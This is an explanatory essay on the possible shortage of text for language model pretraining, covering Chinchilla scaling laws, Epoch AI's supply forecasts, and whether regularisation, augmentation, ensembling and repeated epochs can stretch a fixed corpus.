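# Learning from limited data, and whether its methods work for language model pretraining

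## What does it mean for language models to run short of data?

A language model is a computer program that, given the beginning of a passage, assigns a probability to each possible continuation. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its answers by picking one likely continuation after another. The model learns these probabilities in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, from trillions of words of text, most of it from the public web.

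Until recently, the web held far more text than developers had the computing power to use. Now computing power grows several-fold each year while the stock of human writing grows by a few per cent, so developers can foresee being able to process more text than exists. In *Back to the future*, a Stanford lecture on data efficiency, Hashimoto describes this as a possible return to the older situation in machine learning, when data was scarcer than computing power. Researchers devised many methods for that situation. Whether those methods could make up for a shortage of text depends partly on how much text there is and how a model's quality varies with the amount of text.

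### Tokens, parameters and loss

Developers first split the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about 0.8 words. The model is a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During pretraining, the model repeatedly takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Each time, a procedure called the optimiser shifts every parameter slightly so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability. Through this process, the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason.

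The score is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. A lower loss is better. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. Developers track the loss on the text the model is learning from (training loss) and on text held out of training (validation loss). Only the validation loss shows whether what the model has learned also applies to new text.

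While fresh text is plentiful, the training and validation losses hardly differ, because every training token is new to the model. They diverge once developers run out of fresh text and train on the same corpus again. Each full pass through the corpus is called an epoch. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model on only 200 million tokens for more and more epochs. The training loss kept falling, but past a certain number of epochs the validation loss began to rise. This is called overfitting, and it happens because the model's parameters encode quirks of the training documents that don't help it predict other documents.

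### The Chinchilla law

The standard account of how loss depends on model size and text comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the final losses. It takes its name from Chinchilla, the model they built to test it:

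L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains the three terms. E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because the preceding words rarely determine the next word fully. A/N^α is the loss added when the model is too small to represent all the patterns in language, and B/D^β is the loss added when there is too little text to learn them from. The exponents set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. Both are close to 0.35, so doubling the model or the corpus reduces the corresponding term by a little over a fifth.

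Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total compute for N parameters and D tokens is C ≈ 6ND. With C fixed, a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens. At the best split, moving a little compute between parameters and tokens doesn't lower the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Because α and β are nearly equal, N and D should both grow roughly with the square root of C, so their ratio barely changes with the budget.

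DeepMind's formula, as first published, implies a ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts both the paper's two other estimation methods and the Chinchilla model itself. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research group Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and traced the error to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. Their corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For the training budget of Gopher, DeepMind's previous large model (5.76 × 10^23 operations), these constants give an optimum of about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter, which is close to the rule of thumb of 20.

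Gopher was far from this. It had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and the formula attributes 0.050 of its loss to limited size and 0.132 to limited text. Chinchilla used the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which changes those figures to 0.082 and 0.075. The total falls by only 0.025, but Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

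*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects millions of users would rather train a smaller model on more text, since each answer then costs less to produce. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of tokens to parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 among models that anyone can download. By August 2025 recent models were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, so developers need much more text in practice than the rule implies.

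If D cannot grow, a developer can still enlarge the model, which shrinks the second term towards zero, but the loss never falls below E + B/D^β. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, that limit is about 1.89, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla itself. A developer close to such a limit is data-constrained, meaning that more compute barely lowers the loss without more text or a better way of learning from it. The formula cannot be used to predict the gain from better ways of learning, because it assumes that every token is new. Scaling laws for repeated data therefore have to extend it.

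### How much text there is

Epoch AI also made the best-known estimate of the supply. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, heavily revised in 2024) starts with the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages, then multiplies by about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and divides by about 4 bytes per token. Carrying the uncertainty in each factor through the calculation gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

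The authors then adjust the stock for quality and repetition. Much of the web is spam, boilerplate or near-duplicate text, and they judge that developers can use 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, which the authors count as multiplying the stock by up to five. After both adjustments, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the summary that accompanied the revision, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

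The demand forecast averages two projections. One assumes that training corpora keep growing at their historical rate of about 2.4 times a year. The other calculates corpus size from expected compute, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The median estimate is that demand will reach supply in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

The training corpora of four open-weight models, from Epoch AI's records, give a rough idea of how close models are to running out of data. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 activate only some of their parameters for each token, and the last column counts only those active parameters.

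| Model | Released | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 trillion | 248 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 484 |

A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is a twentieth of the effective stock. If training corpora grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, one that size would match the stock in about three and a half years.

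New writing does little to relieve the shortage, because the amount of text grows much more slowly than the compute used for training. Kim and colleagues put the growth of web text at 3% a year and the growth of pretraining compute at a factor of 4 a year. The compute figure is now probably too low, because Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for the leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. The text figure is less certain. Villalobos and colleagues give a range of 0 to 10% a year, partly because Google's index seems not to have grown for a decade, and Epoch's director Jaime Sevilla told Semafor in 2024 that the figure was about 7%.

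Comparing 1.03 with 4 exaggerates the problem somewhat, because under the Chinchilla law the need for text grows only with the square root of compute. If compute grows fourfold each year, the number of tokens needed doubles. Over five years that is still a 32-fold increase, while the web grows by 16% at the lower rate or 40% at Sevilla's.

### Doubts about the forecast

Villalobos and colleagues have already revised their forecast once. In 2022 they predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They estimated the supply at about 10 trillion tokens, split roughly equally between web text and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could beat curated collections, which multiplied the estimate by five, and that models tolerate several epochs of training on the same text, which multiplied it by another two to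 five. These findings changed what counts as usable data but added no new text. The definition of usable is still vague. Villalobos and colleagues concede that there is no accepted measure of quality, and they call one dataset better than another if training on it gives a better model. Their range of 10 to 40% rests on a couple of filtering experiments.

Private text is the obvious reserve. The same paper estimates that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging services such as WhatsApp each hold about a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion), but demand grows so fast that adding all private text would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half. The paper also gives two reasons to doubt that much of it will become available: using it would violate the privacy of the people who wrote it, and competing companies each hold a part. Licensing is more realistic on a small scale, and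 Fortune (2024) described companies racing to secure high-quality sources and sometimes paying for them.

Images come to about 300 trillion tokens and video to about 1,350 trillion, if one image or one second of video counts as 30 tokens. That assumed rate measures size, not how much a model learns about language from a second of video. The paper concludes that these stocks are too small to prevent a bottleneck. It considers text written by AI more promising, though in 2024 the evidence for it was solid only in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

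The forecast may be weaker on demand than on supply. It assumes that more compute means larger pretraining corpora, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting their compute into reasoning training, which improves a model after pretraining and needs little new web text. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used 5 × 10^26 operations. The forecast has the stock running out when training runs reach 5 × 10^28. At fivefold growth a year, that is just under three years away, but only if pretraining compute grows that fast too. Training small models on much more data would use up the stock sooner. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that it would last until 2027 if developers trained at 5 times the Chinchilla ratio, and only until 2025 at 100 times. The corpora in the table above show that developers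 did not go to 100 times, at least for those models.

So the date is uncertain by years. The shortage itself is less doubtful, since demand that more than doubles annually will use up even a stock several times larger within a few years. Progress would not stop on that date, because developers could keep enlarging their models on a fixed corpus. Epoch estimates that they could increase compute up to a hundredfold this way before the gains level off. Some areas are already short of data. Lovelace and colleagues point to mathematics, code and smaller languages, where the available text is often orders of magnitude less than developers have the compute to use.

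### Measuring savings in tokens

A method that makes better use of text lowers the loss, but a drop from 3.75 to 3.43 is hard to interpret outside the field. The data efficiency multiplier expresses the improvement as how many times more unique tokens a stated baseline would need to reach the same loss. Each token in the corpus is counted once, however many epochs the training runs for.

Kim and colleagues provide a good case to work through. Their baseline, a standard recipe with a well-chosen model size and number of epochs, reached a loss of 3.75 on 200 million unique tokens. A recipe with much stronger protection against overfitting reached 3.43 on the same tokens, and one that also averaged the predictions of several models reached 3.17. (The last two are asymptotes, the losses that fitted curves predict for unlimited model size and, in the last case, an unlimited number of models.)

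How much text would the baseline have needed? Kim and colleagues ran it again on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve, L = E + A/D^α. Across their three recipes the fitted floor E lies between 1.89 and 1.96 and the exponent between 0.23 and 0.24. The middle values, 1.93 and 0.235, are good enough to retrace the calculation:

1. At 200 million tokens the baseline stands 3.75 − 1.93 = 1.82 above the floor.
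2. To match a loss of 3.43, it has to come down to 1.50 above the floor.
3. The corpus must therefore grow by a factor of (1.82/1.50)^(1/0.235), which is about 2.3.

The baseline would need about 460 million tokens to match what the better recipe did with 200 million, or about 2.3 times as much data. The paper's exact figure is 2.29. For the loss of 3.17, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 5.1, and the paper reports 5.17.

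Because the exponent is small, halving the baseline's distance from the floor would take about 19 times as much text. Modest improvements in loss therefore produce large multipliers, and so do modest errors. Kim and colleagues found that their asymptotes varied by up to 0.02 between repeated runs, and a shift of that size changes the multiplier of 2.3 to about 2.15 or 2.4. Extrapolation affects the multipliers more. The best models they actually trained had multipliers of 2.09 with the stronger protection alone and 3.75 with averaging.

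The choice of baseline matters most. The recipe behind the 5.17 has a multiplier of just over 2 when measured against the recipe with stronger protection, even though the models and the loss of 3.17 are the same. A weaker baseline, such as one that stopped after a single epoch, would raise all of these numbers. A fivefold saving over a weak baseline can therefore be a smaller improvement than a twofold saving over a strong one, and multiplying the figures from two papers makes no sense unless the second method used the first as its baseline.

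The multiplier between two recipes can also depend on the amount of text. It stays the same for any amount if the recipes' curves share a floor and an exponent, and the curves that Kim and colleagues fitted come close to this. But their largest corpus held 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of what Llama 3.1 trained on.

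## How did machine learning cope with small datasets?

Before developers could train on the public web, they usually had a fixed dataset small enough to go through dozens of times. Training a large model on it normally led to overfitting. Researchers had many remedies, most of which addressed a problem that statisticians had analysed before neural networks became common.

### Why small samples mislead a flexible model

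Suppose the word "Geneva" occurs twice in a small corpus, and "convention" follows it both times. A model with enough parameters can lower its training loss by giving "convention" a probability close to 1 after "Geneva". If the true probability is 30%, the model will do badly on new text, because other words follow "Geneva" 70% of the time and the model gives them almost no probability. The chance of such a coincidence is only 9% (0.3 × 0.3), but a corpus with thousands of rare words contains hundreds of these coincidences, and a flexible model can fit them all.

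The bias-variance decomposition describes the problem in general. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source and training one model on each. The models will make different predictions for the same new case. If the score is the squared error, its expected value is

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

The bias is the difference between the models' average prediction and the best possible one. The variance is the mean squared distance of the individual predictions from their average. The noise is the part of the answer that no model could predict. A rigid model has low variance but high bias, because it can't represent the true pattern however much data it gets. A flexible model has low bias but high variance on a small sample, because its predictions depend on coincidences in that sample. The logarithmic loss of language models doesn't split into exactly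 this sum, but the same trade-off applies.

One way to lower the variance is to average several models. Suppose the best possible prediction is 10, and models trained on different samples predict 11 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The bias is 1 and the variance is 9, so the expected squared error, leaving out the noise, is 1² + 9 = 10. If we average the predictions of nine such models, and they deviate from 11 independently, the variance falls to 9/9 = 1 and the expected squared error to 2. In general, averaging K independent models divides the variance by K and leaves the bias unchanged.

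Real models are not independent. If every pair has a correlation of ρ and each model has variance σ², the variance of the average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/K

With ρ = 0.5, averaging the nine models only reduces the variance to 4.5 + 0.5 = 5, and adding more models can't bring it below 4.5. Correlation is hard to avoid when there is only one dataset, because every model learns from the same coincidences, such as "convention" appearing after "Geneva". Averaging can only remove the differences that come from the models' random starting parameters and the order of their training data.

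### Methods that restrain the model

Nearly all the models here are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to the result. Most of the network's parameters are these weights.

Weight decay discourages large weights. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, give the classical form, which adds a penalty to the training loss L(w):

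L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty included, each training step becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

The gradient ∇L(w) is the direction in which the training loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets how far each step moves against it. The factor (1 − ηλ) shrinks every weight a little at every step. With η = 0.0006 and λ = 0.1, a weight whose gradient is zero loses 0.006% of its size per step, or about 45% over 10,000 steps. The gradient keeps restoring weights that encode a pattern found throughout the data, but rarely restores those that encode a coincidence that occurs twice. The method therefore assumes that small weights can express the true pattern. AdamW, an optimiser widely used for language models, applies the shrinkage separately from the gradient step.

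Researchers disagree about whether weight decay helps for this reason. D'Angelo and colleagues trained image classifiers that reached zero training error despite weight decay, and found that runs ending with equally large weights could differ in test error. They attribute the benefit to how weight decay interacts with the learning rate. In their account, weight decay keeps the training loss from collapsing to zero, so the noise in the training steps persists and steers the network towards solutions whose outputs change less when the weights change slightly.

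Dropout disables part of the network at random during training. In the original version (Hinton and colleagues, 2012, *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*), each unit has a 50% chance of being absent on each training example. A unit that helps only in combination with a few specific others is then often useless, so training favours units that help in many combinations. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure as sampling from exponentially many "thinned" networks that share their weights. After training, running the full network once approximates averaging the predictions of all of them. Dropout assumes that the data contain several partial clues to each answer, so that a network missing half its units can still find enough of them.

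With early stopping, the developer measures the validation loss during training and keeps the parameters from the point where it was lowest. This works if the network learns broad patterns before coincidences, which is plausible because a pattern shared by many examples repeatedly pushes the weights in the same direction. Early stopping needs no change to the network, but it does require setting aside some data for validation, which hurts most when data is scarce.

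Built-in structure restricts what the network can represent. The standard example is convolution, which applies one small filter at every position of an image. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a unit connected to every pixel needs 50,176 weights per colour channel, whereas a 3 × 3 filter needs nine and reuses them everywhere. The assumption is that a local pattern, such as an edge or an eye, means the same thing wherever it appears. If this is true, the network doesn't have to learn the pattern separately for each position, but otherwise the restriction adds bias that more data can't remove.

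### Methods that bring in more information

Augmentation makes new training examples by altering old ones in ways that should not change the label (the correct answer attached to the example). A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after cropping or mirroring. The developer has to know which changes are harmless for a given task. Mirroring is unsuitable for recognising letters, for example, because it turns a "b" into a "d". Text can be augmented by back-translation, in which a program translates a sentence into another language and back to get a paraphrase. A favourable film review should still be favourable afterwards, provided the translation hasn't lost a "not". In language modelling, however, the model has to predict the words themselves, so paraphrasing a text also changes the correct answers.

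Pseudo-labelling is a form of semi-supervised learning, which combines a small labelled dataset with a large unlabelled one. The developer trains a model on the labelled examples, uses it to label the rest, keeps the labels that the model assigns a high probability, and trains again on the enlarged set. This assumes that confident predictions are mostly correct. If they aren't, the second round of training reinforces the mistakes of the first. The method has no direct use in pretraining, where no text is unlabelled because each token serves as the label for the tokens before it.

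Transfer starts from a network already trained on a task with plenty of data and continues training it on the small dataset. It assumes that both tasks need similar features. When they do, transfer can help more than any amount of care with the small dataset. Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, tried this on about 3,000 photographs of cats and dogs. However long they trained from scratch, they couldn't get near the accuracy of networks that had first learned from a large general image collection. On about 30,000 satellite images, which look quite unlike that collection, training from scratch came close only after an extensive search over training settings and a hundred times more computation. Language model pretraining is itself the data-rich stage from which later tasks transfer, so it can benefit from transfer only if some other source of data is more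 plentiful than text.

Ensembling trains several models from different random starts and averages their predictions, which reduces the variance as calculated above. It relies on the models making different mistakes. But K models take K times as much computation to train and to use.

### A language model trained on under a million words

The Penn Treebank, a collection of American newspaper text with 929,000 training words, was for years the standard benchmark for small language models. In *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014) used it to test dropout on LSTMs, a type of network that reads text word by word while updating an internal memory. Ordinary dropout had not worked well on such networks because it disturbed the memory at every word. Zaremba and his coauthors applied dropout only to the connections between layers, not to those from one word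 to the next, so the damage did not build up as information passed over many words.

They reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words.

| Network | Units per layer | Networks averaged | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 200 | 1 | 114.5 |
| No dropout | 200 | 10 | 80.0 |
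| 50% dropout | 650 | 1 | 82.7 |
| 65% dropout | 1,500 | 1 | 78.4 |
| 65% dropout | 1,500 | 10 | 69.5 |
| 65% dropout | 1,500 | 38 | 68.7 |

The network without dropout was small because larger ones overfitted. Part of dropout's gain therefore came from making a much larger network usable, and the comparison doesn't separate this from dropout's effect on a network of fixed size. The large network also trained for longer, 55 epochs compared with 13.

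The perplexities fit the variance formula surprisingly well. If V is the part of the loss that averaging can remove, averaging K networks should lower the loss by V(1 − 1/K). Averaging 2, 5 and 10 networks without dropout lowered the loss by 0.18, 0.31 and 0.36, and V = 0.39 predicts 0.20, 0.31 and 0.35. For the large dropout networks, averaging 2, 10 and 38 lowered the loss by 0.06, 0.12 and 0.13, which corresponds to a V of about 0.135. So dropout left only about a third as much for averaging to remove, as one would expect if it already works like an ensemble. The formula also explains why going from 10 to 38 networks helped so little. The comparison is rough, because the networks differ in size and the 1/K rule is exact only for squared error.

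The same paper gives an example of how regularisation (the general name for methods that restrain a model) affects accuracy on the training and validation data. On a small set of Icelandic speech recordings, dropout reduced training accuracy from 71.6% to 69.4% but raised validation accuracy from 68.9% to 70.5%.

Better versions of the same methods kept improving results on this benchmark. A year later, *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) used a new variant of dropout to lower the perplexity of a single network trained on the same 929,000 words from 78.4 to 73.4.

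### How much more data was augmentation worth?

Steiner and colleagues measured how much these methods help with images. They studied vision transformers, which apply the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to patches of an image. Vision transformers lack the built-in structure of convolution, so they tend to need either more data or stronger regularisation. They compared ImageNet-1k, which has 1.3 million images, with ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many. For each network size, they tried 28 combinations of dropout, weight decay and augmentation. The augmentation included random distortions and Mixup, which blends two images and their labels.

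The best networks trained on the small dataset with stronger augmentation and regularisation were about as accurate as the same networks trained on the large dataset without them, so in this comparison the two methods together had about the same effect as ten times as much data. Every run already used random crops and mirroring, so the tenfold figure measures only what the stronger methods added. With more computation, networks trained on ImageNet-21k also matched or beat earlier ones trained on a private Google collection 25 times as large.

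The equivalence has several limits. Training on the small dataset took as much computation as training on the large one, because the networks went through the small dataset 300 times and the large one 30 times. The equivalence also held for accuracy on ImageNet, but much less for other uses. When Steiner and colleagues adapted the networks to 19 other visual tasks, those trained on more images were significantly better, even with the same amount of computation. A data efficiency multiplier can therefore be high on the benchmark used to tune the method and lower on other tasks. Augmentation also cannot make up for every shortage of data. In an earlier experiment that Steiner and colleagues cite, heavy augmentation on a tenth of ImageNet-1k improved the result but did not match the result from the full dataset.

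The same methods became harmful when data was plentiful. In 30 epochs of training on ImageNet-21k, any augmentation or regularisation made all but the largest networks worse. At 300 epochs, augmentation helped more of the networks, but dropout and similar regularisation still almost always hurt. If a network isn't yet overfitting, regularisation slows its learning without any benefit.

### Why pretraining dropped most of the toolkit

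Developers at first followed the older practice and trained language models for many epochs. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) lists 100 epochs for GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name, and 40 for Google's BERT. Komatsuzaki argues that this was wasteful, because web text was easy to collect and computation was expensive. The paper recommends enlarging the dataset until a single epoch uses up the computing budget, and removing all regularisation.

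Komatsuzaki compared repeated text with fresh text by training a 45-million-parameter transformer in two ways. One run went through 45 million tokens ten times, and the other went through 450 million tokens once, so both processed the same amount of text. The repeated run needed 65,000 training steps to reach its best loss. The run on fresh text reached that loss in 20,000 steps, 3.3 times as fast. The speedup was 1.9 times for a model with 18 million parameters and 3.3 times for one with 128 million. Dropout only slowed the training on fresh text.

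Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes if you only train…*, explains formally why training for one epoch prevents overfitting. The parameters depend only on text the model has already processed, so a fresh batch is as new to the model as the test set. The loss on that batch is therefore an unbiased estimate of the test loss, and a training step that lowers the expected loss on fresh batches also lowers the test loss. This no longer holds in the second epoch, because the parameters have already adapted to the examples now used to measure the error. In the extreme case, the model can give every continuation in the corpus a probability of 1 and have a training loss of zero.

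Aitchison concludes that ensembles and related methods, which earlier researchers had used to correct overconfident predictions, aren't needed for that purpose when training lasts a single epoch. This argument is about overfitting, and averaging could still lower the loss because networks with different random starts make somewhat different errors. But a developer with more unused text could instead use the same computation to train a larger model on a larger corpus.

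A model trained for one epoch can still have too little data. Its training and validation losses will agree, but both can be high. In the Chinchilla law, the term for limited data, B/D^β, is just as large whether or not the model overfits. Komatsuzaki assumed that the developer could replace 45 million repeated tokens with 450 million fresh ones, which a developer who has run out of text can't do.

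According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, most earlier large language models were trained for a single epoch, though several epochs are standard in the rest of machine learning. Dropout also became less common. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) note that the rate fell from 50% in the original method to 10% in BERT and GPT-2, and that the developers of Meta's LLaMA don't report using it at all. Nobody had tested this change thoroughly, so Liu and colleagues trained BERT and two autoregressive models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, for one epoch with and without dropout. Without dropout, the models had a lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout only in the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it.

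Weight decay is the exception. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports a λ of 0.1 and explains briefly that it provides "a small amount of regularization". *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) calls 0.1 "a kind of default". *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) reports that GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all used it for their main weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also gives 0.1 for the remaining weights trained with AdamW, in a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 110 times GPT-3's 300 billion.

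Weight decay was originally meant to reduce overfitting, but it may also help when there is little to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter language model on mostly fresh text and found almost no gap between training and validation loss, even without weight decay. Adding weight decay still lowered the final training loss. They attribute this to smaller weights, which make each update relatively larger and so act like a higher learning rate, and they could reproduce the same loss curve without weight decay by adjusting the learning rate. Weight decay also kept training from breaking down when numbers were stored at low precision. But *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter autoregressive model learned faster without weight decay in one epoch of 96 billion tokens. When the same kind of model trained on 1 billion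 tokens 96 times, removing weight decay severely damaged it.

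## How often can a corpus be repeated?

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text again. Komatsuzaki's experiment had suggested that this was a poor choice, but it used only small models and a very small corpus. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) tested repetition at a much larger scale, in about 400 training runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens. The central comparison was between runs that had the same model and the same total number of training tokens but different numbers of unique tokens. For example, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained either on 178 billion tokens once or on 44 billion tokens four times.

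The four-epoch run ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than a run on the same amount of fresh text. With more epochs the gap widened, and eventually further passes added almost nothing. The common rule that about four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text comes from this paper.

### How much fresh text is an epoch worth?

Muennighoff and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for "effective data", the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect as the repeated text:

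D̂ = U(1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of epochs after the first, so four epochs mean R = 3. D̂ then takes the place of D in the Chinchilla law. The constant R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and the paper's fit puts it at 15.39. While R is much smaller than R*, D̂ is close to U(1 + R), which means that each epoch counts almost as much as fresh text. As R grows, D̂ approaches a ceiling of U(1 + R*). For a corpus of 1 billion tokens, the formula gives:

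| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective data | Value of one more epoch, relative to fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 billion | 3.7 billion | 80% |
| 16 | 16 billion | 10.6 billion | 37% |
| 64 | 64 billion | 16.1 billion | 2% |

Under the formula, repeating the corpus is equivalent to at most 16.4 billion fresh tokens, and 64 epochs almost reach that limit. Four epochs are equivalent to about 7% less than 4 billion fresh tokens. The difference is hard to see in the loss because, with a Chinchilla exponent of 0.37, it raises the term for limited data by only 2.6%.

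### When the loss rises again

D̂ increases with every epoch, so the predicted loss can only fall. Real losses often rise once a model overfits. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs but removed most of those runs as outliers before fitting their formula. The formula therefore describes how the benefit of repetition fades in runs that did not overfit badly, and a developer can't use it to decide when to stop.

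Lovelace and colleagues proposed a law that can. It counts every repeated token as if it were fresh and then adds a penalty for overfitting. In the simplest form, the penalty has one new constant, P:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token, N/U. For a single epoch, R is zero, and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law.

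To fit the one-parameter penalty, Lovelace and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs. The runs that repeated data used only models of 25 to 500 million parameters and corpora of at most 800 million tokens. On those runs, the effective-data formula explained 58% of the variation in loss, even after the authors refitted R* to their own data, while the one-parameter penalty explained 95%.

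A more flexible version with four constants explained 99%. Its penalty is

P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

with δ = 1.68, κ = 1.35 and γ = 0.64. (P has a different value here, because the other constants change its units.) Doubling the number of repeats multiplies this penalty by 3.2, so each additional epoch does more damage than the one before. Doubling the model multiplies it by 2.5, and doubling the corpus divides it by 1.8.

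The fitted constants can be used to work out when a given model should stop. For 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, the four-parameter law gives these values:

| Epochs | Loss from limited data | Overfitting penalty | Total predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 3.21 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 3.27 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 3.41 |

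The first few repeats reduce the loss substantially and add almost no penalty. From the eighth epoch to the sixteenth, the data term falls by 0.15 but the penalty rises by 0.35. The refitted effective-data formula does not capture this at all and predicts a loss of 3.08 after 16 epochs.

The eight-epoch answer does not hold for every training setup. Lovelace and colleagues also fitted their law to Muennighoff's published runs, including those of up to 64 epochs. The one-parameter penalty again did better than effective data, explaining 94% of the variation among repeated runs compared with at most 87%. But P was 0.003, about an eighth of the 0.023 from their own runs. With all the constants taken from Muennighoff's runs, the model in the table would do best at more than 50 epochs. The two sets of runs differ in architecture, tokenisation and training text, and it isn't clear which difference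 matters most. P also depends on regularisation, since a tenfold increase in weight decay cut it by about 70%. The form of the law seems to carry over to other training setups, but a developer has to measure the constants again for each one.

### A larger model or more epochs?

When the corpus is fixed, a developer with more compute can train a larger model or repeat the text more times. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend training a smaller model for more epochs than the Chinchilla law suggests. Lovelace and colleagues instead recommend favoring a larger model over more epochs, and they trace the disagreement to an error in the earlier analysis.

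Muennighoff's full law discounts parameters as well as epochs. Parameters beyond the Chinchilla optimum for the unique tokens lose value exponentially, with a constant of 5.31. The constant for epochs is 15.39, so in this law extra parameters lose their value sooner than extra epochs do. However, Muennighoff and colleagues fitted only the two discounts to their own runs and took the underlying Chinchilla constants (E, A, B, α and β) from DeepMind's. DeepMind's constants explained just 71% of the variation among Muennighoff's 29 single-epoch runs, which repeated no data, whereas constants fitted to those runs explained 99%.

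Most of the parameter discount compensated for the wrong starting constants. When Lovelace and colleagues corrected them, the constant for parameters rose from 5.31 to 3,294, which means that extra parameters lose almost no value. Muennighoff's law then also favoured larger models and fewer epochs.

A good fit to past runs doesn't guarantee good advice, so Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each law recommended for a given corpus and compute budget:

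| Unique tokens | Compute (operations) | Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | Chinchilla | 280 million | 12 | 25.31 |
| | | Effective data | 500 million | 7 | 23.91 |
| | | Additive penalty | 700 million | 5 | 22.90 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| | | Effective data | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| | | Additive penalty | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
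| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| | | Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| | | Additive penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The additive penalty gave the best model each time, and the same models also had the best average score on 19 language tasks. The differences are small at 10^19 operations. They are much larger at twice that compute, because following either of the other two laws then produced a worse model than following it at half the compute. With the Chinchilla law, doubling the compute raised the perplexity from 18.95 to 20.44.

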